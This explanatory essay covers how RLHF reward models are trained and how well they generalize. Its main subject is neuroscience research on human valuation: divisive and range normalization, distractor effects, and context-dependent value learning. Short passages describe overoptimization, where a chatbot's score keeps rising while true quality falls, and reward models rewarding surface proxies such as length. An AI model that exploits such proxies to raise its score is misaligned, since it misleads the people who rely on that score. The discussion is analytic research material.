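# What the neuroscience of human valuation implies for how reward models should generalize

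## Reward models, and how value is measured in the brain

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, meant to predict how much people would approve of the response. AI developers train it on a large collection of human comparisons, then use its number to train another system, usually a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers use it because for many tasks nobody can write down what success is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can check a sum, but there is no answer key for the poems, so a developer can only ask people which one they like better.

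Subjective value, or how much an option is worth to the person choosing, is the central concept in how economists, psychologists and neuroscientists study such judgments. Some influential theories hold that the brain computes this value relative to the other options and to what the chooser is used to, and that it puts very different goods on one scale. A reward model learns from the human choices this process produces. It may therefore learn to value responses in a somewhat similar way, or it may only learn features, such as length, that happened to go along with approval.

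Lambert points out that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, but a moral principle in debates about AI alignment. Subjective value is different from both.

### How a reward model is made

Reward models are trained on comparisons between pairs of responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses to it, normally written by a language model, and marks the better one. In many interfaces, the annotator also rates how much better it is on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this rating to a win or loss before training. As Lambert notes, the winner is only better than the alternative shown, and both responses may be wrong. The scores that a reward model outputs come entirely from fitting it to these wins and losses, so no one needs to score individual responses for training.

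A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already been trained on a great deal of text and outputs probabilities for the next word. Developers turn it into a reward model by adding a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the response into one number. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a typical case in which developers added a single linear layer to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model with 72 billion parameters.

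Getting from wins and losses to numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It treats the chance that a judge prefers response A to response B as a logistic function of the difference between their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A roughly 73 times in 100. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to other scores. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so their comparisons do not determine how scores for one prompt compare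 with scores for another.

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator actually chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response was ahead by 1 and 1.31 if it was behind by 1. Each training step pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model gave to the chosen response. That strength is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently hardly change it. Developers usually make one pass through the data, because further passes tend to overfit.

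A reward model can lower this loss by using any property of the text that helps distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, whether or not people cared about that property, because the loss doesn't include the annotator's reasons.

Another design, the generative reward model, first writes a critique of the response and then derives a score from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open collection of human comparisons, covers both this design and the ordinary one. Lambert still describes the Bradley-Terry version as the most common.

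### What the score is for

The simplest way to use a reward model is to have it score several of a chatbot's responses to a question, then show the user the top one. Developers call this best-of-N sampling, and it leaves the chatbot unchanged. In rejection sampling, the chatbot writes perhaps 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the developer trains it on the ones that scored best.

During reinforcement learning, the chatbot repeatedly writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes the usual objective as maximizing the expected score, with a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to a reference model, often the chatbot as it was before this stage. The penalty is needed because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and training too hard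 against it can lead to overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

An ordinary reward model scores each response without access to the others. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* points out that the preference between two responses then depends only on their two scores. Adding a third response therefore doesn't change that preference.

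Decision theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It means that the relative preference between two options does not change when a third is added or removed. For example, a café customer might buy coffee on 60 of 90 mornings and tea on the other 30. The café then adds hot chocolate, and the customer buys it on 30 of the next 90 mornings. If the rule holds, the customer buys 40 coffees and 20 teas on the remaining mornings, which is still two to one. If the customer instead buys 30 of each drink, the rule fails, because adding hot chocolate has changed the customer's preference between coffee and tea.

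The Bradley-Terry model assumes this intuitive rule, but whether people follow it is an empirical question. Divisive normalization, a theory in which the brain scales down the value of each option according to the summed value of all the options in the context, predicts that they sometimes will not.

### How researchers measure value

Researchers cannot observe subjective value directly, so they have to infer it. Different methods of doing this measure slightly different things.

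The oldest way to measure value is to watch choices. An experimenter offers a monkey two juices in varying amounts. If the monkey is equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, then a drop of A is worth three times as much to it as a drop of B. The experimenter fits a smooth curve to hundreds of these choices and reads the values off the curve. A developer fits a reward model in much the same way, but pools the choices of many annotators and fits a function that can score any text, whereas the experimenter fits a few numbers for one animal.

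The method averages over many trials, so it hides changes from moment to moment. Its results also depend on which equation the researcher chose to fit, as Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) stress in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a review of the field. A deeper worry is that the reasoning is circular, because values are supposed to explain choices, but researchers can infer those values only from choices. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, a study of monkeys choosing between juices, traces this worry through two centuries of economics.

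Bids give a value for each trial, and the standard way to collect them is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. A participant states the most they would pay for an item such as a snack, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the snack at that price; otherwise they keep their money. Because the bid affects whether they buy the snack but not the price, participants do best by bidding exactly what it is worth to them. Someone who values the snack at $3 but bids $5 may have to buy it for $4. If they bid $2, they may miss the chance to buy it for $2.50.

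The same auction works with monkeys. Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*, trained two monkeys over several years to bid for juice with a lever. Each monkey had a budget of 1.2 millilitres of water on every trial and kept whatever it did not spend.

Ratings are quicker to collect. Khaw, Grab and colleagues (2015), in *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation*, used several methods on the same 30 people. Participants bid for snacks, chose between consumer goods, rated everyday activities on a slider from a frowning face to a smiling one, and answered survey questions about what they would pay for environmental policies. The bids and choices had real consequences, because the experimenters picked a trial at random and carried it out. The slider and survey had none,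 so participants lost nothing by giving careless or flattering answers. Ratings also have no natural unit, and they measure how pleasant a thing would be, which may differ from what a person would pick.

*Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* cites experiments on rats, monkeys and people in which measuring how much a subject would give up for an option and measuring which option it would choose gave incompatible values. Reward models learn almost entirely from choices between options. If a reward model does reproduce human valuation, it will reproduce the values people express when comparing responses, which may not match what the same annotators would have paid for each response or how they would have rated it alone.

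### Looking for value in the brain

In single-neuron recording, a researcher lowers a fine electrode into an animal's brain and counts the impulses of one cell while the animal chooses or bids. The timing is very precise. Hill and colleagues analysed activity in a window that opened 180 milliseconds after a picture signalled the amount of juice and lasted less than a fifth of a second. But such experiments sample only a few hundred cells at most sites, often in only two animals. They also show only correlation, since a cell may fire in step with value and play no part in the decision. Some researchers therefore stimulate a region with a weak current and look for changes in choice, as in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*.

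Neural recordings offer a way out of the circularity described above. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* argues that once a group of cells reliably tracks the values inferred from choices, its activity can serve as a second, separate measure of value. When the two measures differ, something other than value, such as the order in which the offers appeared, has influenced the choice. A developer who has only a record of which responses annotators preferred lacks a second measure.

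Most human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the oxygen level of the blood as a sign of nearby neural activity. fMRI covers the whole brain and needs no surgery, but its signal is indirect and slow; Khaw and colleagues left gaps of six to ten seconds between trials. Researchers usually estimate values from behaviour first and search for brain areas where the signal rises and falls with those estimates, so a mistake in the behavioural model carries over into the map of the brain.

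A few studies use electrodes that surgeons have already implanted in people with epilepsy. Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, recorded from 20 such patients while they bid for snacks. These electrodes can track fast changes in human brain activity, but each contact picks up many neurons together, and surgeons place the electrodes according to medical need.

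Four regions come up repeatedly in this research:

- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, is the cortical area where fMRI studies most consistently find activity that tracks subjective value.
- The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies on the underside of the brain just behind the eyes, and although many researchers think that it represents the values of options, Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, describes a rival theory on which it represents the structure of the task at hand.
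- The striatum is a structure deep beneath the cortex whose lower part, the ventral striatum, receives the chemical messenger dopamine and shows value-related activity in both people and monkeys.
- The parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the head, contains neurons in monkeys whose activity reflects the value of an option at a particular place in view.

Shih and colleagues observe that electrodes often pick up value signals in the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, but very few fMRI studies have found them in the same regions in humans. This discrepancy could reflect a difference between species or a limitation of fMRI, and it is a reason to be cautious about any claim that "the brain" values things in one particular way.

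### What it would mean to generalize

A reward model is useful only if it gives sensible scores to responses that no annotator has judged. For a model trained on comparisons of cooking advice, the easiest new responses to score are those of a familiar kind, such as two answers on how to poach an egg. Developers test this by holding back some of the human comparisons and checking how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher score. It is harder for the model to score answers to new kinds of prompt, such as questions about tenancy law, where a good answer may have different features.

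Responses may also come from a chatbot that has itself been trained to score highly. Even if the subject is still eggs, these responses are no longer a neutral sample, because training has made high-scoring responses more common, including any whose scores are inflated by a flaw in the reward model. A reward model can therefore do very well on held-back comparisons and still fail on these responses. Partly for this reason, developers prefer to collect comparisons on responses from the system they are training, or a close relative of it, as Lambert reports. But the system keeps changing during training, so the comparisons gradually become out of date.

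A reward model's behavior in the harder cases depends on what it has learned. One hypothesis is that it values responses roughly as the brain appears to value options, on a common scale and relative to the alternatives, a local range and a reference point. Its judgments should then shift with context as human judgments do. The other hypothesis is that it tracks surface proxies, such as length or word frequency, that predicted approval in the training data without being the reason for it. Its scores should then change when someone pads a response without improving it, and they should mislead most where longer responses are not better.

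The two hypotheses could both be true or both be false, because one concerns how a network turns what it has detected into a number and the other concerns what it detects. A reward model could score each response relative to a reference point, as a person might, but base the score only on length. Or it could respond to the real merits of an answer, such as whether its facts are right, and score them on a fixed scale that does not depend on context. No published study appears to compare reward model scores directly with value signals recorded from brains, so evidence for or against either hypothesis has to come mostly from behaviour and the mathematics of the models.

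## Divisive normalization and the effect of the other options

If a customer's preference for coffee over tea shifts when hot chocolate is added to the menu, the customer is violating independence of irrelevant alternatives. Divisive normalization is a possible neural explanation for this shift. Vision scientists described it first, and neuroscientists later used it to explain how the brain handles value.

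### From vision to value

Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, and firing uses energy, but the light reaching the eye varies enormously. The visual system therefore signals how bright a thing is compared with its surroundings. *The Normalization of Consumer Valuations*, by Webb, Glimcher and Louie, gives the example of newsprint, which looks the same in a darkened room as in bright sunlight even though it reflects far more light in the sun. The paper traces divisive normalization, in which the pooled activity of many neurons scales down the response of each one, to Heeger's 1992 work on the visual cortex. Louie and Glimcher (2019) extend the same computation to attention, the combining of several senses, and decision making.

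For a choice, the formula takes the value each option would have on its own, multiplies it by a gain, and divides the result by a constant plus the weighted sum of all the values in the context:

$$SV_i = \frac{k\,V_i}{\sigma + w\sum_n V_n}$$

Here $V_i$ is the value of option $i$ on its own and $SV_i$ is its value after normalization. The gain $k$ sets the overall scale, and the weight $w$ sets how much the other options matter. If $w$ is 0, they have no influence. The larger the constant $\sigma$ is, the less the sum in the denominator changes the result.

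Suppose a person can choose between options worth 55, 50 and 18 points. In the pure ratio form, with $k$ and $w$ set to 1 and $\sigma$ to 0, each option's signal is its share of the total, 123. The best option gets 0.447 and the second gets 0.407, with a gap of 5/123, or 0.041. Replacing the worst option with one worth 40 raises the total to 145, which lowers the top two signals to 0.379 and 0.345 and shrinks the gap to 5/145, or 0.034. The signals for the two best options are now about 15% closer together, although the options themselves haven't changed. With $\sigma$ at 50, the gap would shrink by only 11%.

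Even with only two options, the formula shrinks a given difference in value more when both values are higher. Options worth 15 and 10 differ by five, as do options worth 55 and 50, but the normalized gap is 0.2 for the first pair and 0.048 for the second. Webb and colleagues link this to Weber's law, the finding that people need a bigger difference in weight to tell two heavy objects apart than two light ones.

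### Why the place of the noise matters

A smaller gap causes mistakes only if there is noise, meaning random variation in neural activity. Dividing two values by the same total never changes which is larger, and the best option in the example is still 1.1 times as valuable as the second after the division. The effect of noise depends on where it enters.

Suppose the noise enters before the division and, on one trial, raises the value of the option worth 50 to 56. That option now has a higher value than the one worth 55, whatever total the brain divides by. The division shrinks the noise along with the values, so the third option doesn't affect the choice between the other two.

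A better third option makes the chooser worse at telling the other two apart, because it shrinks the gap between their signals but not the noise that enters after the division. If the noise in the difference between the two signals follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the better of the two comes out ahead 79% of the time when the gap is 0.041 and 75% of the time when it is 0.034.

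Webb and colleagues add the noise after the division. They point out that their model is algebraically the same as one that leaves the values unchanged and makes the noise grow with the total value of the options. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether the brain compresses values or becomes noisier when the options are worth more in total, which is one reason recordings from neurons matter to this debate.

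The effect of a third option also depends on the shape of the noise. With the noise that produces the Bradley-Terry model's logistic choice rule, normalization makes the preference for the best option over the second decline steadily as the third improves. With Gaussian noise, the preference declines and then recovers, because a third option nearly as good as the others takes choices mostly from the second.

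Webb and colleagues argue that the brain's errors in handling values come from the ceiling on neural activity. Of all the ways to scale a set of values up or down together, divisive normalization keeps the gaps between them widest because it uses the whole range below that ceiling.

### Evidence from neurons and snacks

The first direct evidence came from the parietal cortex. Louie, Grattan and Glimcher (2011), in *Reward-value based gain control*, studied neurons in monkeys that respond to the value of looking at a particular place. The neurons' responses also depended on the values of other targets in view, and the divisive formula described this dependence precisely.

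In 2013 Louie's group reported matching effects in the choices of monkeys and people. Forty volunteers who had not eaten for four hours bid for 30 snacks in the auction described earlier. They then made 250 choices, each among two of the ten snacks they had bid most for and one of the remaining 20. As the value of the third snack rose towards that of the other two, participants picked the better of those two less reliably. When the third was about as good as the others, participants' reliability partly recovered, as the model with bell-curve noise predicts.

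Webb and colleagues reanalysed these 10,000 choices. Divisive normalization fitted them better than range normalization, which divides by the gap between the best and worst values, and better than a flexible model of noise with no normalization. Only the divisive model reproduced both the decline and the recovery. In the team's new experiment, which varied the number of snacks, people were up to 20% less likely to choose the best one in the largest sets. A divisive model with settings taken from the first experiment predicted these new choices better than two rival models fitted directly to those choices.

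The exact form of the division is less certain. Webb and colleagues used a general formula that raises each value to a power, adds the results, and takes the matching root of the sum. A power of 1 gives the ordinary sum, while a very high power gives almost exactly the largest value, so a poor third option has little effect. They estimated the power at 0.7 in one version of the model and about 26 in another, depending on what else they allowed to vary. The evidence for some kind of division by the context is therefore stronger than the evidence for the simple sum.

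In *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018) looked for the same computation in a region more closely tied to value. Two monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of water and a 50% chance of a different amount, with the amounts shown as pie charts. Of the 101 neurons analysed, 48 tracked the value of one option relative to the other at some stage of the trial. A divisive formula fitted these signals better than nine alternatives, including one based on the range, and explained 40% of the variation in the neurons' average responses.

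On other trials, only one of the two options would pay out, and the monkeys had to take it. The formula performed poorly on these trials, so normalization in this region may depend on the animal having a real choice. In *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning*, Bavard and Palminteri (2023) consider the neural evidence for divisive normalization in the brain's valuation regions scant. Their own experiments are evidence against divisive normalization as an account of how people learn values from rewards.

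### Immediate and temporal context

The sum in the formula covers the context, which can be either the options on offer now (the immediate context) or the options the chooser met earlier (the temporal context). A diner who finds a £30 main course expensive may be reacting to the £15 dishes on the same menu, or to a month of eating in cheaper restaurants.

Zimmermann, Glimcher and Louie (2018), in *Multiple timescales of normalized value coding underlie adaptive choice behavior*, tested temporal normalization with two monkeys that chose between amounts of two juices. The researchers mixed choices that stayed the same throughout the experiment with others in which the amounts varied either a little or a lot around the same average. Both monkeys made the unchanging choices more consistently when the surrounding amounts varied little. The exchange rate between the juices did not change, so the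 monkeys had become more sensitive to differences in value without coming to like either juice more.

Zimmermann and colleagues explain this with two linked circuits that both perform divisive normalization. The fast one settles within a single choice and divides each value by a signal that reflects the options on offer. The slow one, a thousand times slower in their simulation, builds up a signal from many past trials and feeds it into the fast circuit's divisor, so the same two offers can produce a larger or smaller difference in activity depending on earlier trials. The model reproduced the monkeys' behaviour without any explicit information about how variable the rewards were. It is still a proposal about the brain, because the experiment measured choices rather than neural activity, and dividing by the range of recent rewards would also make choices sharper when rewards vary little.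 Khaw, Glimcher and Louie, in *Normalized value coding explains dynamic adaptation in the human valuation process*, apply the same idea to how people's valuations adapt to recent rewards.

Louie and Glimcher co-wrote all the studies described so far that support divisive normalization, while Bavard and Palminteri's study found evidence against it. Tests by other groups are therefore especially important, and their results have been much more mixed.

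### Does a better third option help or hurt?

In choices among three options, researchers call the worst one the distractor. Divisive normalization predicts a negative distractor effect, in which people become less likely to choose the best option over the second-best as the distractor's value rises. In a positive distractor effect, they become more likely to do so.

In 2014 Chau's group reported a positive effect, in which people chose more accurately between two gambles when a third, unavailable gamble was valuable. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* (Chau, Law and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment again alongside newer data. Twenty-one people in a brain scanner chose between rectangles that stood for gambles, whose colour and tilt showed the size and probability of the prize. On some trials a third rectangle appeared, and after a tenth of a second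 a coloured frame marked it as unavailable. Participants then had about a second and a half to choose between the other two.

Chau's group explained this with a model in which groups of neurons, one for each option, compete by exciting a shared pool of inhibitory neurons. A valuable distractor excites the pool more, and the added inhibition slows the competition. The network then has more time to gather evidence about the two real options, so random fluctuations are less likely to determine the choice.

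In *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making*, Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp (2018) repeated the task in four experiments with 147 people and found neither the positive effect nor a dependable negative one. They also reanalysed the 2014 data and concluded that the original result was a statistical artifact.

Their argument depends on the difference between absolute and relative accuracy. Absolute accuracy is the share of all trials on which people choose the best option, while relative accuracy counts only the trials on which they choose one of the top two. Suppose that with a poor distractor, people choose the best option on 75 trials out of 100 and the second-best on 25. With a valuable distractor, they choose the best on 69 and the second-best on 23, and on the other 8 they pick the distractor or run out of time. Absolute accuracy has fallen from 75% to 69%,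 but relative accuracy is still 75%. Only a change in relative accuracy violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Gluth and colleagues found roughly this pattern. In their first experiment, with 31 people, a more valuable distractor clearly lowered absolute accuracy but had no reliable effect on relative accuracy. People chose the forbidden option more often and missed more deadlines. The researchers think this happens because valuable things attract attention even when they are irrelevant, which leaves less time and attention for the decision.

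Two further experiments tested this account. In one, some participants had six seconds to decide instead of one and a half. They chose the distractor on 0.9% of trials, compared with 5.8% for those with less time, and its mere presence no longer lowered their accuracy. A more valuable distractor also seemed to harm accuracy less when participants had more time, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In the other experiment, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 23 people. Participants looked longer at more valuable options, and the time they spent looking at the distractor accounted for all of its effect on absolute accuracy.

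The attention account is convincing for this task, but the task is very different from choosing snacks. People had limited time and could not choose the distractor, whereas participants in the 2013 experiment could choose any of the three snacks and take as long as they liked. Finding no negative effect when people chose between gambles under time pressure does not show that the effect with snacks was spurious.

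### Two effects that may cancel out

Chau and colleagues replied in 2020 that both effects are real but occur in different kinds of trial. They reanalysed their own 2014 data and data from 44 people in Gluth's fourth experiment, and added a new group tested in Hong Kong. When the top two options were close in value and the choice was hard, relative accuracy was higher when the distractor was more valuable. When the choice was easy, this pattern weakened or reversed. An analysis that averages over all trials can miss both effects because they act in opposite directions.

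They explain this with two parallel processes, and whichever reaches a decision first determines the choice. One is competition through shared inhibition, which they associate with the vmPFC, and the other is divisive normalization, which they associate with the parietal cortex. In simulations, the distractor's effect comes mainly from the first process on hard choices and from the second on easy ones, and the distractor has no average effect across all choices. A model that can produce an effect in either direction is harder to refute than one that predicts a single direction, but this model also predicts which choices should show each effect.

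It also predicts that if a parietal area called MIP carries out the division, disrupting MIP should weaken the negative effect and make the positive one easier to see. Kohl, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, using the same kind of gamble with 31 people. On a third of trials, they delivered a burst of five magnetic pulses through the scalp, aimed either at MIP or at a nearby visual area that served as a control.

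On trials without pulses, a better distractor helped on hard choices and hurt on easy ones, as expected, and both effects were medium-sized. With pulses to MIP, a better distractor helped overall, but only when it appeared on the side of the screen opposite the stimulated half of the brain. This fits the anatomy, since parietal neurons mostly respond to the opposite side of space. Pulses to the control area produced no such change.

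This intervention provides the most direct evidence that the parietal cortex contributes to the negative effect in people, but the evidence is statistically weak. The crucial three-way interaction had a p-value of 0.044, and there were too few trials to test whether the pulses acted specifically on easy choices, as the theory requires. Bolton Chau and Matthew Rushworth co-wrote both the stimulation study and the 2020 reanalysis, so an independent replication would be valuable.

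### Distortion before the choice

All these gamble experiments measured value through choices, so they could not show when any distortion arose. In *The timescale and direction of influence of a third inferior alternative*, Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos (2025) separated learning from choosing. They tested 30 people in a laboratory and 68 online, using a task modelled on the 2013 monkey experiment.

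In each of 48 short blocks, participants learned the values of three coloured coins. They saw the coins one at a time, each with a cloud of moving dots that showed how many points it was worth. The best coin was worth 55 or 50 points, the second 5 points less, and the third either 18 or 40. Participants first reported each coin's value on a slider, then chose between coins on 12 trials with all three available and 12 with only two. If the immediate context distorts value, the third coin should influence choices only when it is on the screen. If the temporal context distorts value, the distortion should already appear in the slider reports, and choices should be affected equally whether or not the third coin is available.

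The results suggested that the distractor effect came from the temporal context. In both groups, people reported lower values for the two good coins when the third was worth 40 than when it was worth 18, before they made any choices. Their later preference between the top two was statistically indistinguishable whether or not the third coin was on offer. People who showed a distractor effect with three coins showed nearly the same effect with two (correlations of 0.90 in the laboratory and 0.92 online).

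The fall in both reported values fits divisive normalization and contradicts range normalization, which predicts a rise. The gap between the two values fits divisive normalization less well, because it did not change in the laboratory and shrank only slightly online. Choices showed no distractor effect on average because some people showed a negative effect and others a positive one, and divisive normalization cannot produce a positive effect.

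The most consistent distortion in the experiment lowered the values of both good options together and, on average, did not change which one people picked. A reward model, or any other system trained on such choices, would have had no evidence from which to learn the distortion.

Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos propose that people construct values by sequential comparison. While learning, a person repeatedly recalls two of the coins and judges which is worth more. Memory is noisy, so the better coin usually wins but not always, and its chance of winning is a logistic function of the difference in value. A coin's subjective value is the number of comparisons it has won. A third coin worth 40 beats the two good coins more often than one worth 18 does, so the good coins end up with lower subjective values when the third coin is worth 40.

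Whether the gap widens or narrows depends on how often the person compares each pair. If all pairs come up equally often, competition from the third coin reduces the second-best coin's value more than the best coin's, because the second-best is closer in value to the third, and the gap widens. If the person seldom compares the second coin with the third, this competition has little effect on the second, and the gap narrows. The table applies both versions to coins worth 55 and 50, using the noise setting from the researchers' simulations, and shows the results next to the pure ratio from earlier. The equal version uses 40 comparisons for each pair. The unequal version uses 60 between the top two, 40 between the best and the third, and 20 between the second and the third.

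| Account | Third coin | Best coin | Second coin | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisive, pure ratio | 18 | 0.447 | 0.407 | 0.041 |
| Divisive, pure ratio | 40 | 0.379 | 0.345 | 0.034 |
| Sequential, equal comparisons | 18 | 57.05 | 50.79 | 6.26 |
| Sequential, equal comparisons | 40 | 49.65 | 42.41 | 7.24 |
| Sequential, unequal comparisons | 18 | 68.30 | 42.91 | 25.39 |
| Sequential, unequal comparisons | 40 | 60.90 | 38.72 | 22.18 |

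Sequential comparison fit 53% of participants best in the laboratory and 65% online, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. But the researchers built it to explain a pattern they had already seen, so it needs to be tested on a new kind of task.

They also suggest why the monkeys in 2013 showed a strong negative effect when their own participants did not. The monkeys may have gone on learning during the choice phase, where they saw the reward only for the option they picked. They would have sampled a better third option more often, leaving them less sure of the other two. That would produce a negative distractor effect without any normalization.

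Three coins are easy to remember, so participants may have kept the whole set in mind even when only two were on the screen. Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos accept that the immediate context could still matter when people value unfamiliar options on the spot. Annotators who compare a chatbot's responses are usually in that position, since most responses are new to them. But they also judge many pairs in a row, and what they read earlier could affect their next judgment. A training set that contains only wins and losses does not record that history.

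## Range normalization and reference points

Range normalization, the main rival to divisive normalization, depends only on the best and worst values in the context. It subtracts the worst value from each option's reward and divides the result by the gap between the best and the worst:

$$SV_i = \frac{R_i - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

Range normalization gives the best option 1 and the worst 0, and the others fall in between in proportion. With options worth 55, 50 and 18, the range is 37, so the second option gets 32/37, or 0.86, and trails the best by 0.14. If the third option is worth 40 instead, the range shrinks to 15, the second option gets 10/15, or 0.67, and the gap grows to 0.33. A better third option should therefore make the top two easier to tell apart under this rule, provided that noise enters after the rescaling. Divisive normalization predicts that a better third option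 makes them harder to tell apart.

A simpler version of range normalization divides by the range without first subtracting the lowest value, so the values of the top two options both rise when the third option improves. The full formula keeps the best option at 1 and lowers only the second. Neither version fits Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos's experiment with coloured coins, in which both values fell.

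Adding an option between the best and the worst doesn't change the other options' values under range normalization, but it increases the sum in the divisive formula and so lowers them all.

### Learning values in one context and using them in another

Bavard and Palminteri designed the eight online experiments in *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* around this difference. The experiments had 500 participants in total. In the first, 50 people learned how many points each of ten abstract symbols gave. The symbols came in four fixed groups of two or three, with either a narrow range (14 to 50 points) or a wide one (14 to 86). Each group appeared 45 times. On each trial, participants picked a symbol and then saw how many points every symbol in the group gave, which was usually within a few points of that symbol's average.

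Participants then chose between the symbols in each of the 45 possible pairs four times, without feedback. In 37 of these pairs the symbols came from different groups, so people had to rely on whatever values they had stored while learning. The table shows the values they would have stored under each rule.

| Group | Average points | Divisive rule | Range rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, two symbols | 50, 14 | 0.78, 0.22 | 1, 0 |
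| Narrow, three symbols | 50, 32, 14 | 0.52, 0.33, 0.15 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Wide, two symbols | 86, 14 | 0.86, 0.14 | 1, 0 |
| Wide, three symbols | 86, 50, 14 | 0.57, 0.33, 0.09 | 1, 0.5, 0 |

The divisive rule failed to predict the effect of group size. It gives the 86-point symbol a much lower value in a group of three than in a group of two, but people chose the one from the group of three more often. They showed the same tendency with the best symbols in the narrow groups, though it was not statistically significant. More flexible versions of the divisive rule also failed.

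Bavard and Palminteri fitted each model to the learning trials and then used it, with the same settings, to predict the later choices. The range normalization model predicted them more accurately than the divisive normalization model, and far more accurately than a model that learned each symbol's true average. Participants also rated every symbol from 0 to 100. Their ratings followed the symbol's place between the best and worst of its group, regardless of the group's size.

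Some results fit neither rule. People preferred the best symbols from the wide groups to the best symbols from the narrow ones, although range normalization gives all of them a value of 1, so they had evidently kept some information about absolute amounts. They also chose the middle symbols almost as rarely as the worst ones, although the range rule places them exactly halfway between the worst and the best. Neither rule explains why the best symbol in a group of three did better than the best in a group of two. Bavard and Palminteri suggest that the best of three may benefit from one more favourable comparison, an idea similar to the sequential comparison that Tohidi-Moghaddam and Tsetsos propose.

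To account for the unpopular middle symbols, the researchers raised the normalized value to a power. The best-fitting power averaged about 3, which turns 0.5 into roughly 0.13. They ran two more experiments, with 100 people each, to find out why people valued the middle symbols so little. In some groups, they blocked the best symbol on half or three-quarters of the trials, leaving people to choose between the other two. The share of trials on which people chose the middle symbol rose from about 7% in the first experiments to 48% or 67%, and they later valued it much more highly. The middle symbol's low value had therefore depended on how seldom people chose it, as well as on what it paid.

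These experiments tested values that people learn from outcomes. Bavard and Palminteri accept that divisive normalization may still describe choices between things people can judge on sight, such as snacks. But they argue that earlier tests with such items either left out range normalization or did not give it an equal chance.

### The cost of relative values

Three symbols in the first experiment were each worth 50 points. Two were the best in their groups, and people chose them more often than the third, which was the middle symbol in a group with a wide range of values. This distortion does no harm while the groups stay fixed, because people only need to know which symbol is best in each group to choose correctly. It causes errors when they have to choose between symbols from different groups.

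*Can Visual Fixations Explain Context-Dependent Reinforcement Learning?* (Touchard and Hayes, 2025) shows how large these errors can be. Fifty students learned four pairs of symbols with average payoffs of 15 and 18, 21 and 24, 27 and 30, and 33 and 36 points, then chose between symbols in every possible pairing. When the more valuable symbol had also been the better one in its original pair, as with 24 against 15, they picked it 83% of the time. When it had been the worse one, as with 21 against 18, they picked it only 39% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

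People make this error even when the values differ much more. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalysed an experiment with 800 people that included a choice between a symbol worth 2.5 points on average and one worth 0.75. The first had been the worse of a pair that paid up to 10 points, and the second the better of a pair that paid up to 1. People chose the 2.5-point symbol only 42% of the time, even though it was worth more than three times as much.

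People can partly avoid such errors if they expect to need absolute values. *Human value learning and representation reflect rational adaptation to task demands* (Juechems, Altun and colleagues, 2022) had participants act as consultants to makers of replica cars and antiques. Participants learned the market prices of six items in three fixed pairs, then advised on which items to make. One group chose only within the pairs they had learned, while the other also chose across pairs. Both groups then learned six new items in the same way, so only their expectations differed.

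In a surprise test on all possible pairs of the new items, the group that had experienced mixed pairs chose more accurately. The most informative choices were between an item worth 280, which had been the better of its pair, and items worth 300 and 320, which had each been the worse of theirs. People who had not experienced mixed pairs preferred the item worth 280 to both of the others. People who had experienced them leaned slightly towards the more valuable items, although the difference between the groups was only marginally significant for the item worth 300. An annotator who always compares two responses to the same prompt has had no reason to prepare for comparisons across prompts. If this result carries over, such an annotator will tend to value each response relative to the other response to the same prompt.

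### Neurons with a limited firing range

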